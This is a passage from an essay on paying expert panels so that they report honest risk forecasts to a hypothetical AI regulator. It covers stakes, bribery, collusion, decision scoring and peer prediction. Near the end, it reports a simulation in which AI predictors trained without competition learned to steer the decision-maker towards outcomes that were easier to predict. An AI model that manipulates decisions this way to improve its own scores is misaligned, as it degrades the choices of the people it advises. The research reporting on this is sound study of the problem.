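If the regulator knows what an expert stands to gain, it can take the gain away. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a payment of this kind a compensation rule:

payment = S(r, o) − b(d, o)

Here S is any proper scoring rule, r is the report, o is the outcome, and b is the value to the expert of decision d when the outcome is o. For the expert who gains $500 from a delay, the regulator pays the usual score and deducts $500 if it delays. The deduction cancels the gain, so the expert's total is just the score, which honesty maximises. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best for an expert with a known stake has this form. A scoring rule that ignores the stake therefore can't make honesty best in general.

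The regulator can use such a rule without revealing its threshold, by promising to deduct the value of whatever decision it eventually takes. Hiding the threshold without compensating the expert is weaker, because an expert who can guess the threshold still has a reason to lie. In the running case, anybody who knows the two costs can easily guess it by dividing one by the other.

Getting experts to agree to join is harder. A shareholder who gains $50,000 from a model's release won't join a panel that charges them $50,000 if the regulator approves it. The regulator can instead pay them $50,000 if it delays the release and nothing extra if it doesn't, which gives them the same incentive as the charge would. To ensure that every expert does at least as well by joining, whatever they expect the regulator to do without them, it may have to offer each one as much as the difference in value to them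 between their best and worst possible decisions. A public body would then be paying a developer's shareholders every time it delayed the developer's model.

Compensating an expert costs little if the stakes are small or the expert mostly wants what the decision-maker wants. Boutilier thinks this is common inside companies. In his example, a strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell before paying for its development. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead, but also suffers if the product fails. The officer can also order the division head to answer, and will at least roughly know the division head's interests.

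A regulator that knows only roughly what an expert stands to gain can remove only part of the incentive to lie. Suppose it knows that a delay is worth between $400 and $600 to the expert and a release is worth nothing. If it deducts $500, up to $100 of the stake remains, which makes a lie of up to 10 points worthwhile, compared with 22 points for the whole $500. Removing four fifths of the stake only about halves the largest worthwhile lie because the penalty grows with the square of the lie. In general, if the regulator knows the value of each decision to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the regulator uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint.

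Boutilier also shows how to limit the damage from any remaining incentive to misreport, by making the penalties steepest near the decision threshold, and steeper still if a wrong decision there would be especially harmful. But the regulator has to know which decision the expert gains from, if any. If it deducts $500 for a delay from an expert who had no stake, that expert now has a $500 reason to prevent the delay.

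### What remains when stakes are unknown

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, ask what a decision-maker can achieve without knowing each expert's stake. Their example is a city that has to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of its experts have ties to builders, and others own property that the barriers would make less valuable. The model has these parts:

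- Each of n experts has a belief Qᵢ about the chance of a severe flood and makes a report Rᵢ.
- The target f(Q) is the action the city would take if it could see the beliefs.
- The decision rule F(R) is the action it takes after seeing the reports. It can differ from the target, in case a different rule is harder to manipulate.
- The payment rule must be strictly proper for experts with no stake, and total payments can't exceed a budget β.
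- An action of size A is worth Cᵢ × A to expert i, where Cᵢ can be positive or negative. Ignoring signs, the Cᵢ add up to at most γ.

The size of the manipulation is the gap between F(R) and f(Q). Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the target depends on the experts' beliefs at all, no combination of decision rule and payment rule with a finite budget can always make that gap zero. The graded delay shows why. If the expert with the $500 stake lies by a tenth of a point, they gain $1 and lose one cent. The gain shrinks in proportion to the lie and the penalty shrinks with its square, so a small enough lie always gains the expert more than it costs them.

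A cleverer design can't avoid this, even if the city lets only a few experts matter at any particular combination of reports and spends its whole budget on those few. The proof works by changing the experts' beliefs one at a time, in random order, and adding up how far the target action moves. Since the payments must fit within the budget at every step, they can't give every expert along the way a strong reason to be honest.

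The theorem also gives the size of the manipulation that remains in the worst case. For a target that rises in a straight line with the average belief, with slope ℓ, it is roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n)

apart from constants and logarithms. The graded delay has the same pattern. Its slope is 10, because the delay goes from nothing to a full year as the mean rises by 0.1. Five experts on a $10,000 scale make a budget of $50,000. For one expert with a stake of S, the earlier calculation gives

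S × ℓ² / (2βn) = 500 × 100 / (2 × 50,000 × 5) = 0.1

or a tenth of a year. The slope counts twice because a steeper rule makes each point of exaggeration more profitable, so the expert exaggerates more, and it also makes each of those points move the decision further. If the regulator spread the same rise over 20 points of the mean instead of 10, the manipulation would fall to a quarter.

The result is more useful for these proportions than for exact amounts. With the best payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues offer, their general guarantee for the graded delay is only that the manipulation stays below nine tenths of a year.

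### Why a sharp threshold can't be made safe

If the target jumps by d at some point, at least d/16 of manipulation remains for some set of beliefs, no matter how large the budget or how small the stakes. The invented regulator wants no delay just below 10% and a one-year delay just above it, so d is one year and d/16 is about 23 days. If the action is instead the probability of a delay, d/16 is about 6 percentage points.

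A graded rule doesn't solve this problem when the target is sharp. At an honest mean of 9.9%, the target is no delay, but the graded rule delays the model for almost half a year, so the outcome is far from the target even when no one lies. The regulator can avoid this result only by deciding that it wants a gradual response.

This matters less than it may seem, because the theorem covers which action the regulator takes, not how much a wrong action costs. Near the 10% threshold, the actions are almost equally good for the regulator, and a needless delay at an honest mean of 9.9% wastes only $1 million. The costly lies change the decision when the honest mean is far from 10%, and they require either a large stake or a small penalty.

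### Putting the penalties where they count

Wüthrich and colleagues also propose an "adaptive" payment rule, which comes close to the best possible result for targets made of straight lines. It spreads half of the penalty for misreporting evenly and puts the other half where a report has most effect on the decision. If the regulator consulted one expert and used the graded delay, the rule would penalise misreports between 5% and 15% eleven times as heavily as misreports elsewhere. (Sharma's rule for uncertain thresholds, which keeps some penalty everywhere, works in a similar way.)

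When a panel averages its reports, the adaptive rule is much closer to an ordinary one. Any report below 75% might affect the invented panel's decision, depending on the other four reports, so the penalties are only about 2.3 times as heavy below 75% as above it. In the flood example, where the city's spending rises steadily over the whole range of beliefs, the adaptive rule gives experts exactly the same incentives as the quadratic rule. With 20 experts and a $5 million budget, an expert who reports 90% gets about $125,000 if there is a severe flood and $50,000 if there isn't.

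The regulator can make the rule more effective by limiting each expert's influence. If it counts any report above 25% as 25%, the penalties below the cap are five times as heavy as those above it, and the most manipulation the theory allows falls by two thirds. But the cap also weakens honest warnings. It would reduce the original panel's mean from 13.2% to 10.2%, and the graded delay from ten months to about six.

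Adding members can also reduce manipulation without a larger budget. If the regulator has ten experts instead of five and still spends $50,000, each is paid on a $5,000 scale. The penalty for a lie halves, but so does each expert's influence, so the expert with the $500 stake still exaggerates by 5 points. That lie now adds only a twentieth of a year to the delay. This works only if the new members have no stake in the decision. If each of them also gains $500 from a delay, total stakes rise as fast as the number of members, and the manipulation stays the same.

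Small payments also give experts less reason to work. The three-week test described earlier was worth $100 to an expert on a $10,000 scale. If 100 experts shared $50,000, it would be worth only $5 to each. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their model leaves out effort and the cost of recruiting more people.

A simulation tested the adaptive rule using data on loans of about $80 each to 79 farmers in Uganda, 85% of whom repaid in full. People in the farmers' villages had estimated how likely each farmer was to repay. A lender who lent the full amount to everybody earned 2% of that amount, while one who used the adaptive rule earned 1.9% with ten advisers and 4% with a thousand. A less steep lending rule earned more than lending to everybody, even with ten advisers. These results show that advice can be worth more than the payments it requires, but not that the rule makes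 people honest, because the villagers never faced it and the simulation assumed that they would report truthfully.

### Outbidding a briber

Bribery is easier to prevent than a stake the expert already has, because a briber has to pay to give the expert a stake. In the flood example, the city plans to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the experts' average probability. A construction company makes a 5% profit on whatever the city spends, and can promise experts a share of the total.

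The company would pay that share on the whole project, including the $30 million or more that the city would have spent anyway. If accuracy payments are large enough, a small bribe moves the reports so little that it costs the company more than it earns. The company then offers nothing, and the experts have no reason to lie. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough:

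| Experts | Sufficient budget | Budget per expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 20 | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | $10,000 |

These budgets are sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller ones can work. Suppose the city has one expert and uses the quadratic rule with a scale of B million dollars. If the company offers a share c of the spending, the expert's best lie is 50c/B, which raises the spending by 5,000c/B million. The company's net profit is then

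(0.05 − c) × (A + 5,000c/B)

where A is what the city would have spent without the bribe, in millions. A small bribe raises this profit only if 250/B is greater than A. Since A is at least 30, a scale of about $8.3 million is enough to prevent bribery, a twelfth of the figure in the table. With more experts, the necessary budget falls in the same proportion as before.

The guarantee depends on the city always spending something. If honest advice would lead it to spend almost nothing, the company pays for little besides the increase, and a bribe becomes worthwhile again. This is a problem for an AI regulator because a developer gains from the access the regulator allows, which falls to zero if the regulator delays the model completely. A staged release with some minimum access would restore the condition, but sometimes the danger is too great to allow any access.

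The guarantee also depends on the form of the bribe. A developer that could pay an expert directly for a low report, and check the report afterwards, would not have to pay in proportion to the whole decision. Anonymous reports make such deals harder to enforce because the developer can't check what the expert reported.

### Stakes on a real AI panel

Shares in AI companies are now worth far more than any likely panel budget. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average at over $40 million. If a delay lowered the share price by 0.1%, an employee with $40 million in shares would lose $40,000.

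The next table shows how large the quadratic scale must be for each expert on the invented panel. The middle column gives the scale that makes the original 4-point lie unprofitable. The last column gives the scale that limits lies under the graded rule to one point, or about a week of delay.

| Expert's stake in a full delay | Sharp threshold | Graded delay |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | $10,000 | $1,600 |
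| $500 | $312,500 | $50,000 |
| $40,000 | $25 million | $4 million |

With a sharp threshold and five experts, the regulator would need a maximum budget of $125 million to deal with the $40,000 stake, which is more than the delay costs. Under the graded rule, it would still need $20 million. Real stakes may be larger than those in the invented case. Anthropic reports on its stock-offering website that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day, so even a short delay to a major model could cost a similar company more than $100 million.

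People who leave a company may still own shares in it. OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of shares in August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *IPO前再套现* (李). A rule that excludes only current employees, like the EU's, therefore has to rely on declarations to find the shares that former employees still hold.

Career interests are harder to value. An expert who hopes to work for the developer may want the model released, or may only want to avoid being known for the highest estimate. In the second case, the expert cares about their own reported estimate rather than the decision, so Cᵢ × A doesn't describe their stake. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) suggests that such experts may forecast close to the likely consensus. Anonymity can remove that motive, but it doesn't remove a shareholder's motive to influence the decision.

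Experts with nothing personal to gain can still have a stake in the decision because of their convictions. The expert who believes 20% thinks that a release will cost society $200 million on average and a delay only $100 million. If they value society's money even a millionth as much as their own, the delay is worth $100 to them, which is over six times what the lie would cost them. They may feel obliged to exaggerate for the public good, because the mean of honest reports, 9.2%, would lead to what they see as a terrible mistake. No register of interests would list this stake, and it would be absurd to compensate experts for a danger they sincerely want to prevent.

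Using the median wouldn't solve this, because the expert wants the delay itself and not just a panel figure close to their own belief.

### Experts who coordinate

The calculations so far are for an expert acting alone. If all five experts on the invented panel want a delay, they can raise the mean from 9.2% to 10% by each adding 0.8 points. This costs them 64 cents each, or $3.20 in total, compared with $16 for one expert acting alone. If the total budget is fixed, adding members makes it more expensive for a lone expert to move the mean by the same amount, but a panel that coordinates pays $3.20 whatever its size.

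Experts can gain by coordinating even if they don't care about the decision. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Whether or not it rains, they earn more in total under the quadratic rule if they all report 60%, and they can share the profit. If the original five members of the invented panel all reported their mean of 13.2% instead of their real beliefs, they would earn $999 more in total whatever happened.

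That would leave the mean unchanged but hide that one expert believed 40%. It would also raise the median from 5% to 13.2%, so a regulator that used the median would delay the release instead of allowing it. Neyman and Roughgarden prevent such risk-free profits by making each expert's pay depend partly on the other experts' reports. Their rule doesn't stop every agreement that the experts expect to profit from but could lose money on.

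Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to close that gap by pairing experts at random after they report and paying each the difference between their own score and their partner's. The payments always add up to zero, so the panel as a whole can't profit. Edwards concludes that no smaller group can either, but that seems too strong. If two experts who believe 5% and 15% both report 10%, they earn an extra $50 between them whenever the draw pairs each of them with someone else. Neither of these two papers models experts with a stake in the decision, the case in which coordination is most dangerous.

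Other people can sometimes correct a manipulation. Boutilier cites work by Hanson and Oprea on prediction markets, where people trade on the probability of an event. An attempt to manipulate the price can make the market more accurate, because it gives others a reason to join and trade against the manipulator. But Wüthrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulated prices lasted 60 days, especially in markets with few traders. A panel whose members each give one final report resembles a market with very few traders where nobody can respond to the last trade.

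### Designing a panel around its stakes

Accuracy payments can offset stakes of a few hundred dollars, but not the stakes of a typical employee of a leading AI company, so people with stakes that large should be witnesses rather than panel members. Asking an expert to sell a small shareholding before joining is simpler than estimating its value and compensating for it. Selling works only if the expert gives up the gain, so a sale with a promise to buy the shares back after the decision shouldn't count.

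The regulator should also check how much one expert can affect the decision. Before the panel reports, the regulator can test its decision rule on plausible sets of estimates and see how often a change of 5 points in one report would reverse the action. If this happens often, it can add members whose interests differ, cap the influence of each report, or use a graded action, such as a shorter delay or a limited release. It should prefer the graded action if that would reduce the risk. If the release can't happen in stages, the regulator will have to keep its sharp threshold and be stricter about who gives estimates.

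The facilitator can share the reasons from the first round without the exact numbers, so that nobody can calculate how large a lie would have to be to move the mean across the threshold. This deprives honest experts of some useful information. It seems worth doing if the first-round mean is close to the threshold, but the facilitator should decide before seeing the estimates. If the numbers were withheld only when the mean was close, the experts could infer that it was close.

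Bonuses for accuracy on short-term questions are a sensible way to reward effort, but they don't penalize an expert for lying about the main question. An expert could predict next month's hacking scores perfectly, collect the full bonus and still report 24% on the main question when they believe 20%. Even if the regulator also paid for accuracy on the main question, that lie would cost the expert only $16. The regulator should therefore ask for the evidence behind the 24% and have somebody without a stake in the decision examine it.

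## Scoring forecasts when the decision determines what is observed

The pay calculations so far have assumed that everybody will learn whether the release would have led to an incident. But the regulator learns this only if it allows the release. If it delays the model because the panel's estimate is high, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented an incident or wasted $100 million.

This gives even an expert with no stake in the decision a reason to misreport. Suppose the regulator consults one expert, delays the model if the report is 10% or more, and pays by the quadratic rule on a $10,000 scale. The regulator has to decide what to pay the expert after a delay, and neither obvious answer works.

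If experts are paid nothing when the model isn't released, they can earn money only if it is. An expert who believes the risk is 20% earns nothing by saying so, but can get the model released by reporting just under 10%, and would then expect to earn about $8,300.

The regulator could instead ask for a forecast under each action and score only the forecast for the action it takes. In this simplified case a delay removes the whole risk, so an expert who forecasts 0% for a delay is sure to collect $10,000 if the regulator delays. An expert who believes that a release carries a 5% risk expects $9,525 from reporting honestly, and can raise that by $475 by reporting 10% and causing a delay.

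### Always taking the best-looking action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how general this problem is. They considered a decision-maker who asks one expert for conditional forecasts and always takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome, another has a 25% chance, and the expert's score follows the logarithmic rule. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, which is as hard to predict as a coin toss, and the expert averages −0.69. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the expert averages −0.56.

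Othman and Sandholm show that no symmetric scoring rule, which rewards accuracy without favouring any outcome, can guarantee that the expert will lead this decision-maker to the best action. Rules that pay more for good outcomes can guarantee this, but they still can't strictly reward accuracy about the actions not taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends this result to a more general setting, where forecasts about other actions can affect the expert's pay only by changing which action the decision-maker takes.

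The same difficulty arises in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Forecasters take turns updating a public forecast for each possible action, and the organiser pays them for improving on the previous forecast. The decision-maker then acts on the final forecasts, and the organiser cancels payments for forecasts about actions not taken.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how the last forecaster in a market can gain by lying. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but puts solar at only 1/3. If the forecaster reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the correction to solar earns nothing because solar's outcome is never observed. If the forecaster corrects solar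 but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the forecaster believes is the worse investment, and the correction earns an expected $1,111 on a $10,000 scale.

Similarly, an expert who discovers a danger that everyone else on an AI panel has missed earns a reward for accuracy only if the regulator releases the model anyway.

### Drawing lots and dividing by the probability

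Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of happening. The decision-maker turns the forecasts into a probability φ for each action, draws one at random, and pays

(ordinary score for the chosen action) / φ

An action's score counts only if the decision-maker takes that action, which happens with probability φ. Dividing the score by φ cancels this out. The expert's expected pay is then the same as if the decision-maker took every action and scored every forecast, so changing the decision no longer changes it. Chen and colleagues compare the method to marking an exam when a teaching assistant has time for only one question per student. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

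Suppose the hypothetical regulator still releases a model with 5% probability when the panel judges it too risky. If it releases such a model, the payment scale rises from $10,000 to $10,000 / 0.05 = $200,000. An expert who reports a 40% chance of an incident gets nothing for that forecast if the regulator delays the model, $168,000 if the regulator releases it and there is no incident, and $128,000 if there is one. If the expert believes the 40% forecast, the average payment is $7,600, the same as under the ordinary rule if every model were released.

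The method assumes that experts care only about their average pay, have no stake in the decision, and don't try to mislead later forecasters in order to profit from correcting them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that experts don't need to know the exact probability of each action being chosen, as long as they trust that every action has some chance.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated software agents that learned how to report from the payments they received. The agents had private clues about two urns, and a decision-maker chose one, hoping to get an urn with mostly red balls. When the decision-maker chose by lottery, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the better-looking urn, they learned to manipulate the decision-maker, although its decisions were often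 still surprisingly good.

### Why no regulator would do this with a dangerous model

If the panel's estimate is 13.2%, a release costs the regulator an average of $32 million more than a delay, so a 5% chance of random release costs an average of only $1.6 million. It also creates a 0.66% chance of a billion-dollar incident that the regulator could have prevented. After such an incident, the regulator would have to explain to the victims, and probably to a court, why it used a random draw to release a model that its own experts considered too dangerous.

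The regulator would be tempted to ignore the draw, and Chen and colleagues accept that a promise to follow it may not be credible. If the experts expect the regulator to ignore the draw, they also expect no payment for a forecast of serious harm, so they again have a reason to understate the danger.

Making the random release rarer doesn't solve this. At one chance in a million, the scale would be $10 billion per expert. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that moves the risk of large payments to a third party, but an insurer couldn't undo the attack. If the regulator instead limits every payment to $10,000, the scale has to start at $500 when the release probability is 5%. The 4-point lie that cost an expert $16 in the previous section would then cost 80 cents.

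Judging advisers by their results has a similar drawback. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that we can find out which of two decision-makers is better without seeing what would have happened under the other choice, but only by accepting worse decisions while testing them.

### Paying for a recommendation

The regulator doesn't have to draw lots if it pays the expert for good results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action that the decision-maker then takes. They prove that a payment scheme makes honesty the expert's best strategy only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's success. For example, the hypothetical regulator could pay the expert $10,000 minus a hundred-thousandth of its own losses.

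| What happens | Regulator's loss | Expert's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Release, no incident | $0 | $10,000 |
| Release, incident | $1 billion | $0 |
| Delay | $100 million | $9,000 |

An expert who believes the risk is q expects $10,000 × (1 − q) from a release, which is more than $9,000 only if q is below 10%. The expert therefore recommends what the regulator would choose if it shared the expert's belief, and nobody has to know what the other action would have led to. The shares also reward useful work, since the three-week test from earlier sections, worth up to $28 million to the regulator, is worth about $280 to this expert.

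The regulator can also reward a forecast this way by using the ordinary quadratic rule after a release and paying a flat $9,100 after a delay. An expert who puts the risk at 10% expects exactly $9,100 from a release. An expert who puts it at 20% now gets $9,100 for reporting honestly, instead of an expected $8,300 by hiding the danger. An expert who puts it at 5% would lose an expected $425 by causing a delay.

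This method can't reward honesty about everything the regulator might want to know. An expert whose estimate is 20% gets $9,100 whether they report 20% or 90%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payments can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and the expected value of the recommended action. The payments can't also reward accuracy about how the damage might vary, because the expert would then favour actions with predictable results, even bad ones.

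If a panel averages its reports, the payment after a delay has to differ between experts. In the previous section's example, the fifth expert causes a delay by reporting 24% or more. After a delay, that expert should receive $8,176, the payment that someone who believes 24% would expect from a release. If the expert believes 20%, they expect $8,400 from reporting honestly, so exaggerating to 24% now costs them $224. The other experts' reports determine the payment after a delay, so the fifth expert can't raise it by lying.

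If the experts report at the same time, they don't know where their own threshold will be, so an expert who believes the probability is 40% has a reason to avoid saying 90%. The others might all report close to zero, and then an honest 40% would lead to a release and a slightly higher expected payment. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) uses this kind of uncertainty instead of random decisions. In its model, experts start from shared assumptions about what the others may know, but don't see their reports. On a real panel that has exchanged first estimates, this uncertainty will give less protection against dishonest reports.

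Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn that, in markets with several experts, nobody should be able to sell shares they don't own. An expert who did so would profit if the project went badly, and so would want the regulator to make a bad decision. But banning such sales makes it harder to reward someone for correcting a colleague's excessive optimism.

### Staged trials, proxies and smaller decisions

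The regulator can also ask about something it will observe whatever it decides. If it gives every new model to a few vetted security teams for a month before deciding, the experts can forecast whether any team will complete a simulated attack on a company. The regulator scores the forecasts at the end of the month, so its later decision can't affect the scores. But a trial with vetted users won't show which criminals would use the model, and it is too small to reveal most rare incidents. For the most dangerous models, even a trial may need strict containment.

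*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) develops the idea of scoring experts against a proxy, something observable that is correlated with the outcome. In the simplest version, the decision-maker has private evidence. The experts forecast what that evidence shows, and the decision-maker pays them according to how well their forecasts match it, then takes whichever action looks best.

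Suppose the regulator has a confidential test that fails two thirds of the models whose release would lead to an incident and one third of the others. An expert who believes the chance of an incident is h should forecast a 1/3 + h/3 chance that the model fails. If the expert says 40%, the regulator can infer that h = 20%. But a 4-point lie about the incident moves the test forecast by only 1.3 points, so it costs the expert $1.78 instead of $16. With a test that fails 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others, the same lie would cost $10.24. A regulator that wants honest forecasts should therefore pay for a better test before it increases bonuses.

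The method requires the test to provide evidence independent of the experts' own, and the experts must not learn the result early. The regulator must also report the result truthfully, so it should deposit a sealed copy with the record-keeper before collecting any forecasts. If the regulator has no test, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one expert a share of the regulator's success in return for revealing their evidence, which then serves as the proxy for the others. That expert can't forecast or make deals with those who do.

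Random draws are still useful when every option is acceptable. Suppose the panel recommends two more weeks of testing for some minor updates to existing models. The regulator could release one in ten of these updates without the tests, and multiply the scoring scale by ten for those it releases. It would then observe some of the outcomes it normally misses by being cautious. But forecasts about minor updates are only limited evidence of skill at judging dangerous models, and an expert who is honest about minor updates can still lie about a major release.

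### Making experts compete

Hudson removes the need for random decisions by scoring experts against each other. Each expert is paid their own score minus the average of the others' scores. These payments are zero-sum, and the regulator can add a fixed fee so that nobody has to pay. The weighted lottery described earlier has the same form. An expert can't gain by steering the regulator towards a predictable action, because that makes the other experts' forecasts more accurate too.

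Suppose two experts know that the risk of an incident is 5%, and the regulator uses the lower of their reports. If both say 30%, the regulator delays the model and each gets only the fee. But either could then report 5%, get the model released and expect to win $625 from the other. If the true risk is 20% and both say 5%, either could switch to 20% without stopping the release and expect to win $225. In equilibrium, the regulator takes the action it would choose if it knew the true risk. The experts can still misreport the risk of a release that doesn't happen, but if one exaggerates wildly, the other can profit by getting the model released.

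Using the lowest estimate would be reckless on the invented panel, where it is 2%. Hudson proves that using the mean also works with two experts. With three or more, it works if the experts can respond to a lie as a group, or if the regulator occasionally leaves one randomly chosen expert out of the mean. Hudson also shows that competing experts can have a strict incentive to be honest about several actions when the regulator chooses at random only among actions it would accept if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a catastrophic release.

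These proofs assume that all the experts know the same true probabilities, but a regulator forms a panel because its members know different things. Suppose one expert has evidence that the risk is 20% and knows that a colleague who lacks this evidence will report 5%. If both reported honestly, the mean would be 12.5%, the regulator would delay the model, and the better-informed expert would win nothing. By reporting 14% instead, that expert lowers the mean to 9.5%, gets the model released and expects to win $189 from the colleague's mistake. The expert also has a reason to withhold the evidence from the panel's discussion.

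Competition does not protect against lying if all the experts agree to lie. Two experts who both want a delay can each report 30% and get the same fee as if they had both reported the truth. Experts with outside stakes therefore still need the precautions from the previous section.

Hudson is mainly concerned with AI systems that make predictions, which fit the assumptions better because a developer can run two copies of a model with the same information and stop them from communicating. Hudson trained predictors in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Those that competed became more accurate about all the actions, while those trained without competition learned to steer the decision-maker towards outcomes that were easier to predict, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier. Competition also worked when the two predictions came from slightly different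 versions of one model. This is encouraging, but an insurer and a model tester differ much more than those versions did.

For human experts, joint scoring seems best suited to questions on which they have all seen the same evidence. Its fixed total cost would appeal to a public body, but its competitive pay discourages experts from sharing information that only they have, which the regulator needs on the main question.

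### Rewarding experts for naming the outcomes that matter

An honest forecast can still mislead the regulator if the question groups outcomes it should separate. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company that can keep its old software or install a new version.

| Outcome | Value to the company | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
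| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When the forecast lists all four outcomes separately, the old software has an average value of 7.6 and the new version 7.45. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure, and the company assumes that half of all failures are major, the averages become 7.1 and 7.825, and the company wrongly chooses the new version. Combining the two kinds of success would not have changed the decision.

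Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always get a single expert to name the right set of outcomes, because the decision-maker can't tell when a simple list omits something important. Their solution is to have one expert propose a list and let a second divide its categories further. The payments favour short lists, but if the longer list changes the decision, the second expert gets a bonus at the first one's expense. The first expert should then propose the shortest list for which further detail wouldn't change the decision. In another version, the first expert can respond with still more detail and avoid the penalty if this changes the decision back.

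A second expert on the hypothetical panel could earn the bonus by treating the $6 billion attacks separately. In the earlier example, these attacks lowered the regulator's threshold for delaying release from 10% to 6.7%. If the panel puts the risk at 8%, which is below the first threshold but above the second, the distinction changes the decision from release to delay.

So far, Hudson and colleagues have tested the method only on AI models. In one experiment, a model learned to reveal an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and a second model still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. In another, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. A simple request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that described the payment rules produced fewer tests and more correct decisions than the ordinary prompts.

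The method assumes both experts have the same beliefs. In its basic form, it also starts from a forecast that already covers every outcome in detail. A human expert who adds a category would usually have to estimate its probability too, and could invent a frightening figure to win the bonus. Hudson and colleagues deal with this by adding zero-sum payments for accuracy, which brings back the problem of private information.

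A regulator could still use a simpler version when drafting its questions. Before any expert gives a probability, it could pay someone outside the panel a small fee for each missing outcome or distinction they identify that could plausibly change the decision. The regulator can judge whether an omission qualifies from its own costs and threshold, so it can pay immediately, whether or not it later releases the model.

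## Rewarding judgements about outcomes that cannot be checked

Suppose the regulator also asks how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, because it has to decide how strictly to treat whole classes of future models. Unlike the question about cyberattacks, this one will be settled too late to reward most of the experts, or by a catastrophe that makes money useless. This is a different problem from the regulator's own decision hiding the outcome.

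An expert who discounts the future by 5% a year values a promise of $10,000 in 2100 at about $270 today. At that discount rate, the 4-point lie that cost $16 in earlier sections would cost 43 cents.

A further problem is that nobody can spend a bonus after the catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser about its risk of bankruptcy. The firm can pay the adviser afterwards only if it survives, so the adviser does best by reporting zero risk. Similarly, an expert who believes a catastrophe is 20% likely, and can enjoy the payment only if there isn't one, expects $7,680 from an honest report under the quadratic rule and $8,000 from reporting 0%. The regulator could pay first and reclaim the money if no catastrophe happens, but the experts would have died by then, so it would have to collect from their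 heirs.

The main substitutes for scoring against the outcome pay experts immediately, by comparing their reports with other people's. They all give a weaker guarantee than a proper scoring rule, because honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is each expert's best choice if the others are honest too. Lehmann therefore advises against using them wherever somebody can check the outcome.

### Peer prediction

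The simplest way to compare experts' answers is to reward agreement, but this gives each expert a reason to hide what the others don't know. In Lehmann's example, two people label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to earn points by writing just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

Paying experts for agreeing with each other can reward false reports. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and two testers each run their own test. Suppose also that a safe model passes a test 85% of the time and a dangerous one 45% of the time, the probabilities used in an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). A tester whose test fails should think the model is 79% likely to be dangerous, but that the other test is still 54% likely to pass.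 If the regulator paid $10,000 for agreement, this tester would earn $714 more on average by falsely reporting a pass. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues developed for product reviews, avoids this by paying each tester according to how well their report predicts the other's.

Under peer prediction, the regulator instead does the following:

1. It asks each tester privately for a result.
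2. It calculates what each report implies about the other one. A pass implies a 71% chance that the other tester also reports a pass, and a fail implies 54%.
3. It scores the implied probability against the other tester's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

With the quadratic rule and a $10,000 scale, a tester whose test failed would earn an average of $7,513 by admitting the failure and $7,204 by claiming a pass. The tester doesn't have to calculate anything, but must believe that the other tester is honest and that the regulator has used the right probabilities.

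AI experts may well disagree with the regulator's probabilities. Suppose the tester initially thought the model was only 5% likely to be dangerous. After a failed test, the tester still thinks the other test has a 79% chance of being a pass. This is closer to the 71% chance the regulator assigns after a pass than to the 54% it assigns after a fail, so lying now earns the tester $568 more. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) designed a version for people whose starting beliefs are private and differ.

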